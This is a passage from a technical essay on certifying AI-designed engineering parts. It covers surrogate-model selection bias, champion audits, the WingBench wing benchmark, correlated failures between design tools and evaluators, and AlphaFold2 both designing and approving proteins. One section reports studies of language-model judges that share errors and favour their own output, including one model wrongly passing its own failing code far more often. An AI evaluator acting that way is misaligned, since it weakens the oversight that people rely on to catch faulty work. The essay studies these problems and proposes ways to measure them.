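Abubakar, Assabil and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *Decision-Gated Surrogate-Assisted Stochastic Optimization*, an engineering study of how much solar power to connect to an electricity network. They trained one surrogate on data alone and required another to respect physical laws as well. The two had nearly identical errors on data held back from training. But when the surrogates were used to screen designs as an optimiser would, 44.4 percent of the designs were valid with the data-only surrogate and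 93.4 percent with the physics-constrained one.

### Predictions may propose, but only reference evaluations may certify

Since accuracy is not enough, Ma and Zhao propose limiting what a surrogate's predictions may be used for. Predictions may influence which candidates to try, how to train the next surrogate and where to search. Every conclusion that someone will rely on, including a decision to reject a candidate, stop searching or report a value, must come from reference evaluations, meaning physical tests or trusted computations.

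They prove that this rule is sufficient in their setting. If the uncertainty bands come only from reference evaluations and are statistically valid, the conclusions hold with the stated confidence whatever the surrogate predicts, even if someone built it to mislead. A poor surrogate can waste reference evaluations, but it doesn't weaken this guarantee.

They also show what can happen without the rule. This version of their construction uses invented figures. Bracket P has a true safety margin of zero, and bracket Q has a margin of 50 MPa. The surrogate reverses the two margins. A program keeps an average margin for each bracket, with an uncertainty band of 100/√*k* MPa on either side after *k* results. It certifies the bracket with the higher average once the two bands no longer overlap.

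Suppose the program counts the surrogate's predictions as measurements. In each round it adds another 50 to P's record and another zero to Q's, so the averages stay at 50 and zero while the bands shrink. In round 17 the bands extend 24 MPa either way, so P's band starts at 26 and Q's ends at 24. The program then certifies P, the bracket with no margin, without having run any tests. The band would have been reasonable for 17 independent measurements, but P's record contains 17 copies of the same wrong prediction.

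Engineers could accidentally validate a surrogate against its own predictions. One engineer might fill gaps in a database with the surrogate's predictions, and a colleague might later use that database to validate the surrogate. Labeling each record as a prediction, a measurement or a solver run would prevent this.

In one of Ma and Zhao's experiments, a search used a biased surrogate's predictions without checking them. The reported value of its final choice was 0.43, but the true value was 0.34. With checks, a search guided by a good surrogate needed 94 reference evaluations to reach a target quality, compared with 204 for a random search.

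The rule still allows predictions in certification evidence. For example, a maker could correct a surrogate's predictions using reference evaluations and widen their uncertainty accordingly. But the construction rules out giving a prediction the same standing as a measurement.

The proof also assumes that the reference evaluations are right apart from random noise. In certification, the reference is often a solver that may also have produced the surrogate's training data. If that solver treats a flexible joint as rigid, a maker can follow the rule and still certify a weak bracket. Abubakar and colleagues checked each of their 80 final designs in 500 new scenarios, and all 80 passed. They call this independent certification, in a computational rather than a regulatory sense, although the checks used the same simulator that produced the surrogates' training data.

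### Auditing the champions

If a maker wants to know how often its surrogate's champions fail, it can test champions. Ma and Zhao's audit works like this:

1. Freeze the surrogate. Fix the pool size, the method of generating candidates, the definition of a failure and the number of rounds.
2. Draw a new pool of candidates.
3. Let the surrogate choose the champion.
4. Run a reference evaluation on the champion only, and record whether it fails.
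5. Repeat with a fresh pool until the planned rounds are complete.

If 1 percent of champions failed, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 rounds would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. So 300 rounds without a failure support the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 percent of champions fail. For other limits, the number of rounds needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit, so a 5 percent limit takes about 60.

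If there is a single failure, 300 rounds are no longer enough. A maker that wants to allow for one failure needs about 473 rounds, and should commit to that plan in advance. Otherwise it could keep adding rounds until the result looks good, and the 95 percent figure would no longer apply.

The pool size does not appear in the calculation because each round tests the outcome of the whole selection. The audit therefore needs 300 evaluations, while random testing would need 30,000 for the same assurance with pools of 100. On Yeh's workstation, the audit would take about 6 days and the random tests about 20 months.

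In Ma and Zhao's experiments, the audit correctly separated the two nearly identical surrogates. Ma and Zhao also compared 432 surrogates on how much value was lost by trusting each one's choice. After 120 rounds, a related audit, which compares each champion with one fresh candidate, ranked the surrogates with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 across six conditions, compared with 0.33 to 0.80 for R². The audit has an advantage because it samples the process whose outcome it predicts, but that is also the reason to use it. With the same 120 reference evaluations and the same 20 percent target, conformal margins calibrated on random candidates failed for up to 99 percent of champions, while limits set by auditing champions failed for at most 15 percent.

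Many optimisers change a design step by step instead of picking from a random pool. A maker can treat each complete optimisation run as one round, vary the starting shape or load between runs, and check the design each run returns. The calculation still works if the runs are independent and resemble those in which the maker will use the surrogate. Thind and colleagues apply the same principle when they calibrate on returned designs.

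The audit gives a failure rate but does not show that any particular bracket is safe, so a maker with one bracket to certify should run the reference evaluation on that bracket. An audit is worth doing when a surrogate will choose many designs. Ma and Zhao used audited surrogates to look for designs in the top 1 percent and still checked every champion once. For 100 designs, this took about a fourteenth of the reference evaluations that random drawing would have needed, including those used for the audit and the training data. The saving would be smaller compared with a good conventional optimiser.

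### When an audit result expires

An audit result applies to one surrogate, one way of generating candidates and one pool size. Retraining the surrogate invalidates the result, because the new version can be bad even if the old one was good. After an audit, the maker has 300 compute-intensive solver results for exactly the designs that matter, and adding them to the training data would probably improve the surrogate. The retrained surrogate would still need a new audit with new champions.

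A change to the optimiser can also affect how often a surrogate fails. Ma and Zhao trained some linear surrogates only on below-average candidates, and these failed most often with medium-sized pools and less often with larger ones. An audit with small pools can therefore overstate or understate the failure rate with large pools. It can also mislead if the maker lets the optimiser run longer, allows thinner corners or changes the loads.

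Ma and Zhao tested gradual change by mixing a growing share of weak candidates into the pools. They had set each limit with an audit of 120 rounds, so that at most 20 percent of champions should fall below it. The old limits held until about a fifth of the candidate distribution had changed. When about two-fifths had changed, up to 27 percent of champions fell below them. In all 48 cases, a new audit of the same size produced a limit that held. A maker rarely knows how far its candidates have drifted, so repeating the audit after any deliberate change is safer.

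A computational certificate can also become invalid when the setting changes. When Abubakar and colleagues applied their chosen solar design to other networks, it removed voltage violations on 69-node and 85-node networks, but it caused excessive voltage on a 33-node network and raised losses there by 63 percent.

None of Ma and Zhao's tasks was a certification case. They needed tasks with known answers, and a maker of aircraft parts has no table of true stresses for every possible shape. The mathematics of the audit carries over to certification, but the measured failure rates and savings may not. Their guarantees also cover only single choices from a pool, and leave open how to certify a step in a longer sequence of decisions, where trusting a wrong result can affect every later step, as it could when training a driving network.

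### Picking a good design is easier to check than picking the worst case

Surrogates also select evidence. In the wing example, surrogate E screened 4,000 load cases and chose 20 for the solver. Checking those 20 shows whether E predicted their stresses correctly, but not whether E left out a case with a higher stress, because nobody checked the cases it left out.

Ma and Zhao prove that finding a design that is good enough can take far fewer reference evaluations with an audited surrogate. But they also prove that certifying the best item on a fixed list takes at least one reference evaluation of every item, if one item reveals nothing about the others. The same reasoning applies to certifying the worst item.

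An audit can check for missed cases by comparing the case the surrogate picks in each round with one fresh case, which takes two reference evaluations per round. To support a 10 percent limit on serious misses with pools of 100, it needs 5,990 evaluations, and Ma and Zhao prove that no other kind of audit can do much better. By the same formula, a surrogate that picks one case from 4,000 would need about 480,000 evaluations for a 5 percent limit, far more than the 4,000 needed to run the solver on every case.

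Real load cases are related to one another. If stress changes smoothly with speed and weight, solver runs at well-spaced points provide evidence about the cases between them. The maker then has to justify how smooth it takes the change to be, without relying on the surrogate.

### WingBench and designs the solver cannot score

In the studies discussed so far, every reference evaluation returned a result. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, November 2026) examines what happens when many do not. In this benchmark, optimisers and AI agents design wings for flight close to the speed of sound. Each wing has 38 variables, and its score is the ratio of lift to drag, averaged over three speeds. A surrogate predicts this score in about a second, while the fluid-dynamics solver takes about 30 processor-core hours to compute it.

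In each run, a search method may use the surrogate up to 4,096 times and the solver 32 times. The solver returns either a score or the type of failure. The method then recommends one wing. The benchmark grades that wing separately and does not return the result to the method.

The solver returned no score for 4,009 of 6,629 requests (60 percent). In 2,730 of these cases, the program could not produce an acceptable mesh around the wing. Most of the rest ran out of time or stopped with an error during the flow calculation. The surrogate gave little warning of these failures because it was trained only on successful calculations, and it often predicted high scores for wings that the solver could not handle.

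Yang and colleagues tried to predict the failures from 4,544 earlier designs. They scored the predictors by AUC, the chance that a predictor rates a failing design as riskier than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the earlier designs, three standard predictors scored between 0.65 and 0.71. On 3,840 designs proposed by optimisers, they scored between 0.41 and 0.75, and at low lift none scored above 0.52. A model trained to detect unreliable designs can lose accuracy on the designs an optimiser selects, just as the surrogate can.

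An appendix to the study explains the surrogate's optimism with the same argument as the formula above. It adds that the error spread is largest far from the training data, where optimisation leads, and that selection favours designs whose failure the surrogate cannot predict, because the score does not penalise those failures.

The records of individual runs show this. One AI agent tested a wing with a predicted score of 32.8, and the solver gave 32.1. The next wing had a predicted score of 35.7, but the solver gave only 33.2. The agent then began to penalise wings far from the training data, and its next wing scored 33.4. In another run, the predicted score rose from 18.3 to 19.1 between two wings, while the solver's score fell from 16.0 to 15.7.

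### What solver feedback changed

The benchmark also compared ways of using solver results. Three methods used the same optimiser, CMA-ES, which repeatedly samples designs around the most promising region. The first ignored the solver's results, the second used them to choose the next wing from a fixed archive of 64, and the third used them to guide which new wings it generated. Another method used the same kind of guidance with a different optimiser, differential evolution, which combines existing designs.

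| Method | Solver requests with a score: low lift | Medium lift | High lift | Valid final wings, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, no feedback | 0% | 26% | 37% | 9 |
| CMA-ES, feedback reorders the archive | 0% | 27% | 35% | 9 |
| CMA-ES, feedback changes new proposals | 4% | 77% | 77% | 26 |
| Differential evolution, feedback changes new proposals | 29% | 62% | 62% | 30 |

Reordering the archive did not help, probably because its wings had similar meshing problems and surrogate errors. Feedback helped when it led to different wings. The comparison is imperfect because the methods also used their surrogate evaluations at different times, and each method had only ten runs at each lift level.

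At medium lift, all ten runs with guided proposals produced a valid wing, but only four of the ten runs of CMA-ES without feedback did. The average scores of the final wings leave out the six failed runs, so on those scores alone CMA-ES without feedback would have looked slightly better, at 33.2 compared with 33.0 for guided proposals.

A champion audit needs a rule for designs that the solver can't score. Suppose a maker audits 300 champions, and the solver returns no score for 180 of them while the other 120 pass. Ignoring the 180 would be wrong, because they may be the most unusual designs and the ones the surrogate overrates most. The 120 passes support an upper limit of about 2.5 percent on the failure rate, but only for champions that the solver can score. A maker making a claim about all its champions should count a missing score as a failure until another reference evaluation settles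 it.

A failed calculation does not prove that a wing is physically infeasible. When Yang and colleagues retried 1,913 wings that had failed at the meshing stage, one meshed successfully with the original settings and 605 did with more mesh layers. They have not yet run the flow solver on the new meshes, so how good those wings are is unknown. Time limits caused 31 percent of the failures in the study of conventional optimisers, and a faster computer might have completed some of those calculations. For certification, a failed run leaves evidence missing, and the maker may need a better mesh or a wind-tunnel test to supply it.

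### Training surrogates to be cautious

An earlier remedy was to train the surrogate so that it avoids overrating unfamiliar designs. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, did this for problems where designers have a fixed set of past results and can't run new tests during the search. During training, their method starts from known designs and takes 50 steps in whatever direction raises the surrogate's prediction. The designs it reaches are likely to be overrated, so training pushes their predictions down. It also pushes predictions for the known designs up, to keep the surrogate from underrating everything. The quantity that training minimises is

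½ · average of (*ŝ* − *y*)² on known designs + *α* · (average *ŝ* on the designs reached − average *ŝ* on known designs)

where *ŝ* is the prediction and *y* the known result. If *α* is too small, the surrogate still overrates unfamiliar designs. If it is too large, the optimiser cannot move away from the known ones. Trabucco and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the surrogate does not overrate designs close to the training data. Their method gave the best results on four of seven test problems.

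The surrogate's caution is tied to the search used in training. In their method the optimiser takes the same number of steps as that search, so that it stays among designs for which the surrogate was trained to give cautious estimates. A maker that uses a different optimiser, or runs it for longer, may leave that region. *ROMO* (2023) also points out that a search starting from mediocre designs has to pass through many unfamiliar ones to reach a good one, so the surrogate must be reliable over a much wider range than the area around the best known designs.

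Ma and Zhao tested a simpler kind of cautious surrogate, trained to predict a low value that the true result should usually exceed. Two surrogates made by the same procedure overrated 9.0 and 11.6 percent of random candidates by more than the tolerance. With pools of 100, the first caused no problems, but 30 percent of the champions chosen by the second fell short of the value a maker would have promised based on it. On a different task, a cautious surrogate overrated 4.8 percent of random candidates and none of its champions. Cautious training can reduce overrating, but a maker still has to audit the particular surrogate it uses.

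*Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) restricts the optimiser more directly, by rejecting any proposed wing that is more than a fixed distance from its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data. An assessor can check this kind of limit more easily than a penalty hidden in a network's training. The limit does not remove the selection effect among the remaining wings. The study used 60 further simulation runs to test whether the limit had been cautious enough for the wings the optimiser selected.

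## Estimating how often both are wrong together

Search alone can make the winning design look better than it is, and a component shared by the design tool and the evaluator adds to the problem. To judge how much the sharing matters, a maker needs to estimate how often both fail on the same design.

Suppose a design tool produces a faulty design 2 percent of the time, and the evaluator misses 5 percent of faults. If the misses have nothing to do with how the faults arose, then 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 percent of designs, are faulty and still pass. Now suppose half the faults have a cause that also affects the evaluator, which always misses them. The figure becomes

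0.02 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 1.05 percent,

which is more than ten times as high. Improving the evaluator on the other faults hardly helps. Cutting its miss rate there from 5 to 1 percent lowers the total only to 1.01 percent.

### Formulas for joint failure

For each design task, let *D* be 1 if the tool's design is faulty and 0 if not. Let *E* be 1 if the evaluator would pass a faulty design for that task and 0 if not. If *p*_D and *p*_E are the averages of *D* and *E*, then

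joint failure rate = *p*_D · *p*_E + *c*

where the covariance *c* is the average of (*D* − *p*_D)(*E* − *p*_E). It is positive when the two tend to fail on the same tasks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as *ρ*√[*p*_D(1 − *p*_D) · *p*_E(1 − *p*_E)], where *ρ* is the correlation between the failures. The formula assumes nothing about why they fail, but all the figures must come from the same set of tasks. The joint rate can never exceed the smaller of *p*_D and *p*_E.

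In the example, the shared cause affects 1 percent of tasks. If the evaluator misses 5 percent of faults on the other tasks, *p*_E is 5.95 percent and *ρ* is 0.28. Testing the evaluator on random tasks would therefore give a miss rate of about 6 percent instead of 5, which would alarm few people.

Reliability engineers often use a *common-cause fraction*, or beta factor. This is the share *β* of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backup. For a design tool and an evaluator,

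joint failure rate = *p*_D · [*β* + (1 − *β*) · *m*]

where *m* is the evaluator's miss rate for faults without a shared cause. With *p*_D at 2 percent and *m* at 5 percent:

| Common-cause fraction | Faulty designs that pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.12% |
| 5% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 0.29% |
| 50% | 1.05% |
| 100% | 2.00% |

A *β* of only 5 percent nearly doubles the rate at which both are wrong together. The formula assumes that a shared cause always makes the evaluator miss the error and that all other misses are independent. For hardware, engineers can estimate *β* from the failure records of similar equipment, but surrogates have no comparable records yet.

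### Why separately built programs fail together

Two programs can also fail together when their developers share nothing but the task. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this by the difficulty of the inputs. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a program fails on input *x*, if we pick it at random from all the programs that developers might have written. If two teams work independently, both of their programs fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

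joint failure rate = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

A variance is never negative, so the joint rate is at least the product of the separate rates. Suppose *θ* is 1 percent for nine-tenths of bracket designs and 11 percent for the tenth with thin corners. Each program then fails on 2 percent of designs. Two independent programs would both fail on 0.13 percent of designs, whereas multiplying their separate rates gives 0.04 percent.

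In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of *θ*_A and *θ*_B replaces the variance. If the second method is less reliable on bolted joints instead of thin corners, and no bracket has both, the joint rate in the example falls to 0.03 percent, slightly lower than independence would give. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a negative covariance of this kind as unlikely in practice and treats the Eckhardt-Lee result as the worst case.

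Both models describe the average pair of programs, as Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, point out. A maker has one particular design tool and one particular evaluator, which may do much better or worse than average. Both models also assume that, for any given input, the two developments are independent. A shared base model or dataset breaks this assumption and adds another term:

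joint failure rate = *p*_D · *p*_E + covariance of the difficulties + covariance due to sharing

Removing a shared component reduces only the last term. If thin corners are hard for every surrogate, two surrogates developed independently will still tend to fail on them.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. The expected benefit depended on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another.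 Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults.

Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent, but on some inputs as many as eight programs failed at once. If failures had been independent, the chance of this happening even once in a million tests would have been less than one in a trillion. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

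Proponents of the method, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and former students of his, objected that the student programmers had worked casually and tested too little. They believed a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own experiments as evidence. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also found that the failures were not independent, so the evidence on independence favours Knight and Leveson.

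A second program can still be useful despite their result. Groups of three, with a majority vote, failed on about 0.004 percent of inputs, roughly a seventeenth of the rate for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen by a factor of nearly 500. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, similarly conclude that diversity clearly brings some benefit but that its size is hard to establish.

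Many of the faults behind the joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Knight and Leveson concluded that the programs failed together because of what the input required them to compute. Similarly, in certification, an evaluator can pass a bad bracket without having the same fault as the design tool, because any error that makes it underestimate the stress by enough has the same result.

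Language models have made extra programs cheap to produce, and people are again experimenting with multiple versions of the same program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Versions written by one model have more in common than programs written by 27 different students.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Most recent measurements concern language models, because researchers can give hundreds of them the same questions. The figures do not apply to stress surrogates, but they show how far from independent models' errors can be, even when the models come from different suppliers and have different designs.

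*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51, where independence predicts fewer than one. With an average correlation *φ* of 0.39 between the errors of two judges, the number of independent judges that *k* judges are worth is

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

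Failure rates for pairs of evaluators can still understate how often a larger group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, examined 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics questions. All 67 were wrong on 17 questions, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the failures of every pair predicted only 2.3 percent. A maker that adds a third or fourth evaluator should therefore count how often all of them fail together. The 5.2 percent figure rests on only 17 questions, and its 95 percent interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent.

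Common ancestry makes two models more likely to share errors, but their suppliers' names don't reliably reveal it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.9 percent, although the study found no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong.

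Gorbett and colleagues measured both terms of the joint-failure formula. They asked 15 open models from five families whether claims were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

| Share of false claims that both accept | Product of the separate rates | Added by correlation | Total |
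|---|---|---|---|
| Models' own answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

The probes made fewer joint errors because they were more accurate. Greater independence between their errors contributed very little. Disagreement between two probes revealed only about two-fifths of the more accurate one's errors.

Pairing models from different families did little to reduce joint errors. With one kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the joint error rate fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind, the joint error rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a maker learns far more from measuring its own pair than from knowing that the evaluator comes from another company.

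### Whether models favour their own output

A learned judge may also give some designs higher scores because of their source. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers were more like their own. The average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84, and a relationship remained after controlling for accuracy.

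Clear criteria do not prevent a model from favoring its own faulty work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 language models to judge whether computer code would pass particular tests, and a program could check the answers. They divided the rate at which each judge wrongly passed its own failing code by the rate at which it wrongly passed failing code from unrelated models. The ratio was between 0.8 and 2.2 for ten judges but about 20 for OpenAI's GPT-5, even though 97 percent of GPT-5's verdicts were right. In a separate test of how well models follow instructions, using a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

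A model's failures are concentrated on problems that it finds hard, where it is also likely to judge badly. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checking whether the judge still favoured it. In one test, a small Llama model favoured its own wrong answers 33.5 percent of the time, but favoured those of other models even more often. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty about hard questions explained on average about 90 percent of the measured self-preference. About half of the individual results remained statistically significant with the control.

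This control separates the covariance of the difficulties from the covariance due to sharing. A faulty design that passes is equally unsafe in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the evaluator is more likely to pass faulty designs from tools that share its components, an unrelated evaluator of the same quality would help. If the errors coincide only because the task is hard, the maker needs a more accurate evaluator or a physical test.

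### Proteins that one model designed and approved

Protein design provides a direct test, because laboratories can make hundreds of designs and see whether they work. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) used AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, both to create designs and to evaluate them. They started with random sequences and made changes that raised AlphaFold2's confidence that several copies would fold and join into a symmetric assembly. They then picked 150 designs with high confidence scores and produced them in bacteria. Almost none yielded a useful amount of soluble protein. Of the few that did, none had both the intended number of copies and measurements that fitted the predicted structure.

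Wicky and colleagues kept the predicted shapes but used a separate model, ProteinMPNN, to generate new sequences for them. These also passed the AlphaFold2 check. This time 71 of 96 designs produced plenty of soluble protein, and at least 21 had the right number of copies. When checked with a different structure predictor, RoseTTAFold2, most of the original sequences got low confidence scores, but almost all the new ones passed. This second check would therefore have helped flag the problem with the first set, but passing it did not guarantee that a design in the second set would work.

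The experiment does not isolate the effect of shared weights. The original search used AlphaFold2 hundreds of times per design, versus a few dozen for the new sequences, so it had more chances to exploit errors. Wicky and colleagues also tested only approved designs. Their results show that nearly all of the first 150 approvals were wrong, but not what share of all faulty designs AlphaFold2 would have missed.

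AlphaFold2 was a much more useful filter for designs it had not helped to make. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, physics-based software proposed binders, proteins meant to attach to a particular target. For each target, the laboratory tested about 15,000 designs chosen by physical criteria and about 5,000 selected using AlphaFold2. The AlphaFold2-selected designs succeeded 8 to 30 times as often, according to *AlphaFold two years on*. The contrast with the results of Wicky and colleagues is large, but this is not a controlled comparison because the proteins and the definition of success differ.

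One possible reason for the failures is that such predictors are not sensitive enough to some changes in the sequence. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) altered up to 40 percent of the amino acids in 200 proteins, sometimes deliberately making them unstable. The newer AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same structures. A design tool that relies on such a predictor gets no signal to avoid unstable sequences.

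The overlap can also do less harm than in the first experiment. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) had Anthropic's AI models design binders for 15 targets, using three structure predictors to rank the candidates. In the laboratory, 354 of 1,320 designs bound. Shanehsazzadeh measured how well predictors separated the binders from the failures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random ordering scores 0.31. The three predictors used in the ranking scored 0.52, and seven others scored 0.57. The gap is small, and part of it may exist because the designs had already passed a filter based on the first three, which left less variation in those predictors' scores.

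The average includes one target, a bacterial protein called MBP, where all 90 designs failed to bind. Their median confidence score was only slightly below that of targets where many designs worked, so a maker that checked only the scores would have had no reason to single out MBP.

Different predictors do not always make the same errors. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used several predictors to select the top 1 percent of the same designs, and each selection contained largely different true binders. This is good evidence that the predictors miss different good designs, but weaker evidence that one would reject the bad designs another accepts.

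Engineering studies rarely test designs by experiment. *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (2026) used the same surrogates to enlarge the design tools' training data and to grade their designs, because each full simulation took about 96 processor-core hours. *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* (2026) graded airfoils with nine surrogates, which all ranked the competing design methods in the same order. As with the three airfoil networks described earlier, this agreement does not rule out an error in the data the surrogates were trained on. Felten and colleagues used an optimiser with surrogates to find power-electronics designs, then checked the designs with a circuit simulator. In all ten runs, the simulator's results differed significantly from the surrogates' predictions.

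When an AI model designs a certified aircraft part, vehicle or medical device and the same model or a related one approves it, both can be wrong. No published study appears to have used physical tests to measure how often this happens, so for now each manufacturer has to measure it for its own tools.

### How few joint failures an ordinary test contains

The obvious approach is to let the design tool produce some designs, have the evaluator judge them, and check each one with a reference evaluation. With the rates from the opening example, the results would look like this:

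| Designs checked | Faulty designs expected | Joint failures expected, independent | Joint failures expected, half shared | Chance of seeing none, independent | Chance of seeing none, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 90% | 35% |
| 300 | 6 | 0.3 | 3 | 74% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 10.5 | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 3 | 31.5 | 5% | Nearly 0 |

A maker that checks 100 designs and finds no joint failures has learned very little, because that result occurs about a third of the time even when half the faults have a shared cause. About 300 checks can reveal that much overlap. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the joint rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 checks with no joint failures. That many solver runs would take two months on Yeh's workstation.

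The evaluator's miss rate is no easier to estimate, because only faulty designs provide evidence about it. If 20 of 1,000 designs are faulty and the evaluator misses one, the 95 percent confidence interval for its miss rate runs from 0.1 to 25 percent. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment could justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates required of such software.

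### Seeding faults to measure the covariance

Seeding faults gives the maker many more faulty designs to learn from. It can work as follows:

1. List the kinds of fault that could matter. Include the specific errors that each shared component could carry, and ask someone outside both teams to add more.
2. For each kind, write design tasks that invite the fault, such as a bracket that becomes lighter if its corner is dangerously thin. Keep these tasks out of all training data.
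3. For each task, have an engineer prepare a design that contains the fault, and confirm the fault with a reference evaluation that does not use the shared components.
4. Run the design tool on every task, and use the reference evaluation to see whether its design contains the fault.
5. Run the evaluator on every design from step 3, and record whether it misses the fault.

Suppose a maker does this for 400 tasks and gets these invented results:

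| | Evaluator misses the engineer's fault | Evaluator catches it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design tool produces the fault | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Design tool avoids the fault | 30 | 290 | 320 |
| Total | 60 | 340 | 400 |

The tool fails on 20 percent of the tasks and the evaluator on 15 percent. If they were independent, both would fail on 3 percent, or 12 tasks. They both fail on 30 tasks, or 7.5 percent, so the estimated covariance is 4.5 percentage points. An approximate 95 percent interval for *N* tasks is

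*c* ± 1.96 × √{[average of (*D* − *p*_D)²(*E* − *p*_E)² − *c*²] / *N*}

which here runs from 2.6 to 6.4 points. It excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evaluator misses 38 percent of the faults on tasks where the design tool fails, but only 9 percent on the others.

This covariance could still come entirely from difficult tasks. To check, the maker can adapt the control that Roytburg and colleagues used and also run the evaluator on the tool's own 80 faulty designs. Suppose it misses 44 of those, compared with 30 of the engineer's designs for the same tasks. If both sets of designs exceed the stress limit by similar amounts, task difficulty cannot explain the difference. The likely causes are a shared component or a search that exploited the evaluator's errors. Repeating the test with an unrelated design tool that uses the same evaluator to guide its search would help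 distinguish these causes.

The tool's own designs also give the best estimate for ordinary use. The evaluator misses 55 percent of their faults, with an interval of about 43 to 66 percent. If 2 percent of the tool's designs in normal work are faulty, and those faults resemble the seeded ones, about 1.1 percent of all designs are faulty and pass. Uncertainty in the miss rate gives a range of 0.9 to 1.3 percent. A maker that instead used the 15 percent miss rate for the engineer's faults would have estimated 0.3 percent.

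Seeded faults seldom occur in the same proportions as the faults the tool produces in ordinary work. The maker should therefore estimate the miss rate *mᵢ* for each kind of fault *i*, multiply it by the frequency *wᵢ* with which the tool produces that kind, and add up the results. A few kinds may account for most of the total. Splitting 80 faulty designs among ten kinds leaves only about eight for each, so the maker may have to seed more of the common or dangerous ones.

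When learned judges give verdicts, some of their shared errors can be found without a reference evaluation. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about each claim and its opposite. For a bracket, this would mean asking separately whether its stress is above the limit and whether it is not. If two models each accept both statements, they share at least one error. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method revealed 30 to 78 percent of their shared errors, depending on the dataset. It cannot reveal errors that both models make consistently, and it does not work for a surrogate that returns a single stress value.

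Seeding also measures only the kinds of fault someone thought of. An engineer who has never seen a riveted joint slip will not seed that fault, and the solver, the surrogates and the list of tasks may all treat the joint as rigid. The maker should therefore also physically test a random sample of the ordinary designs that the evaluator passed, and add any new kind of fault to the list.

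## What existing independence rules require

Safety standards have long required formal kinds of independence, but they differ in what they separate: the people who do the work, the organisations that employ them, the tools, the data or the causes of failure. A maker can follow one of these rules exactly and still use a simulator and a design tool that share an AI component.

In the wing example described earlier, surrogate D scored the layouts and surrogate E chose the load cases for the compliance report. Both came from one supplier's base model, which flattens stress peaks at small holes. An independence rule helps here if following it would reveal the common base model or lead the maker to run a check that does not depend on that model.

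### Separate staff, management and money

The engineering association IEEE published the current edition of its verification and validation standard, IEEE 1012-2024, in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). An explanatory annex to the 2004 edition defined independence by three parameters (IEEE, 2005). An applicant should check the wording in the current edition before relying on this definition.

- *Technical independence* means that the checkers did not develop the software, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools.
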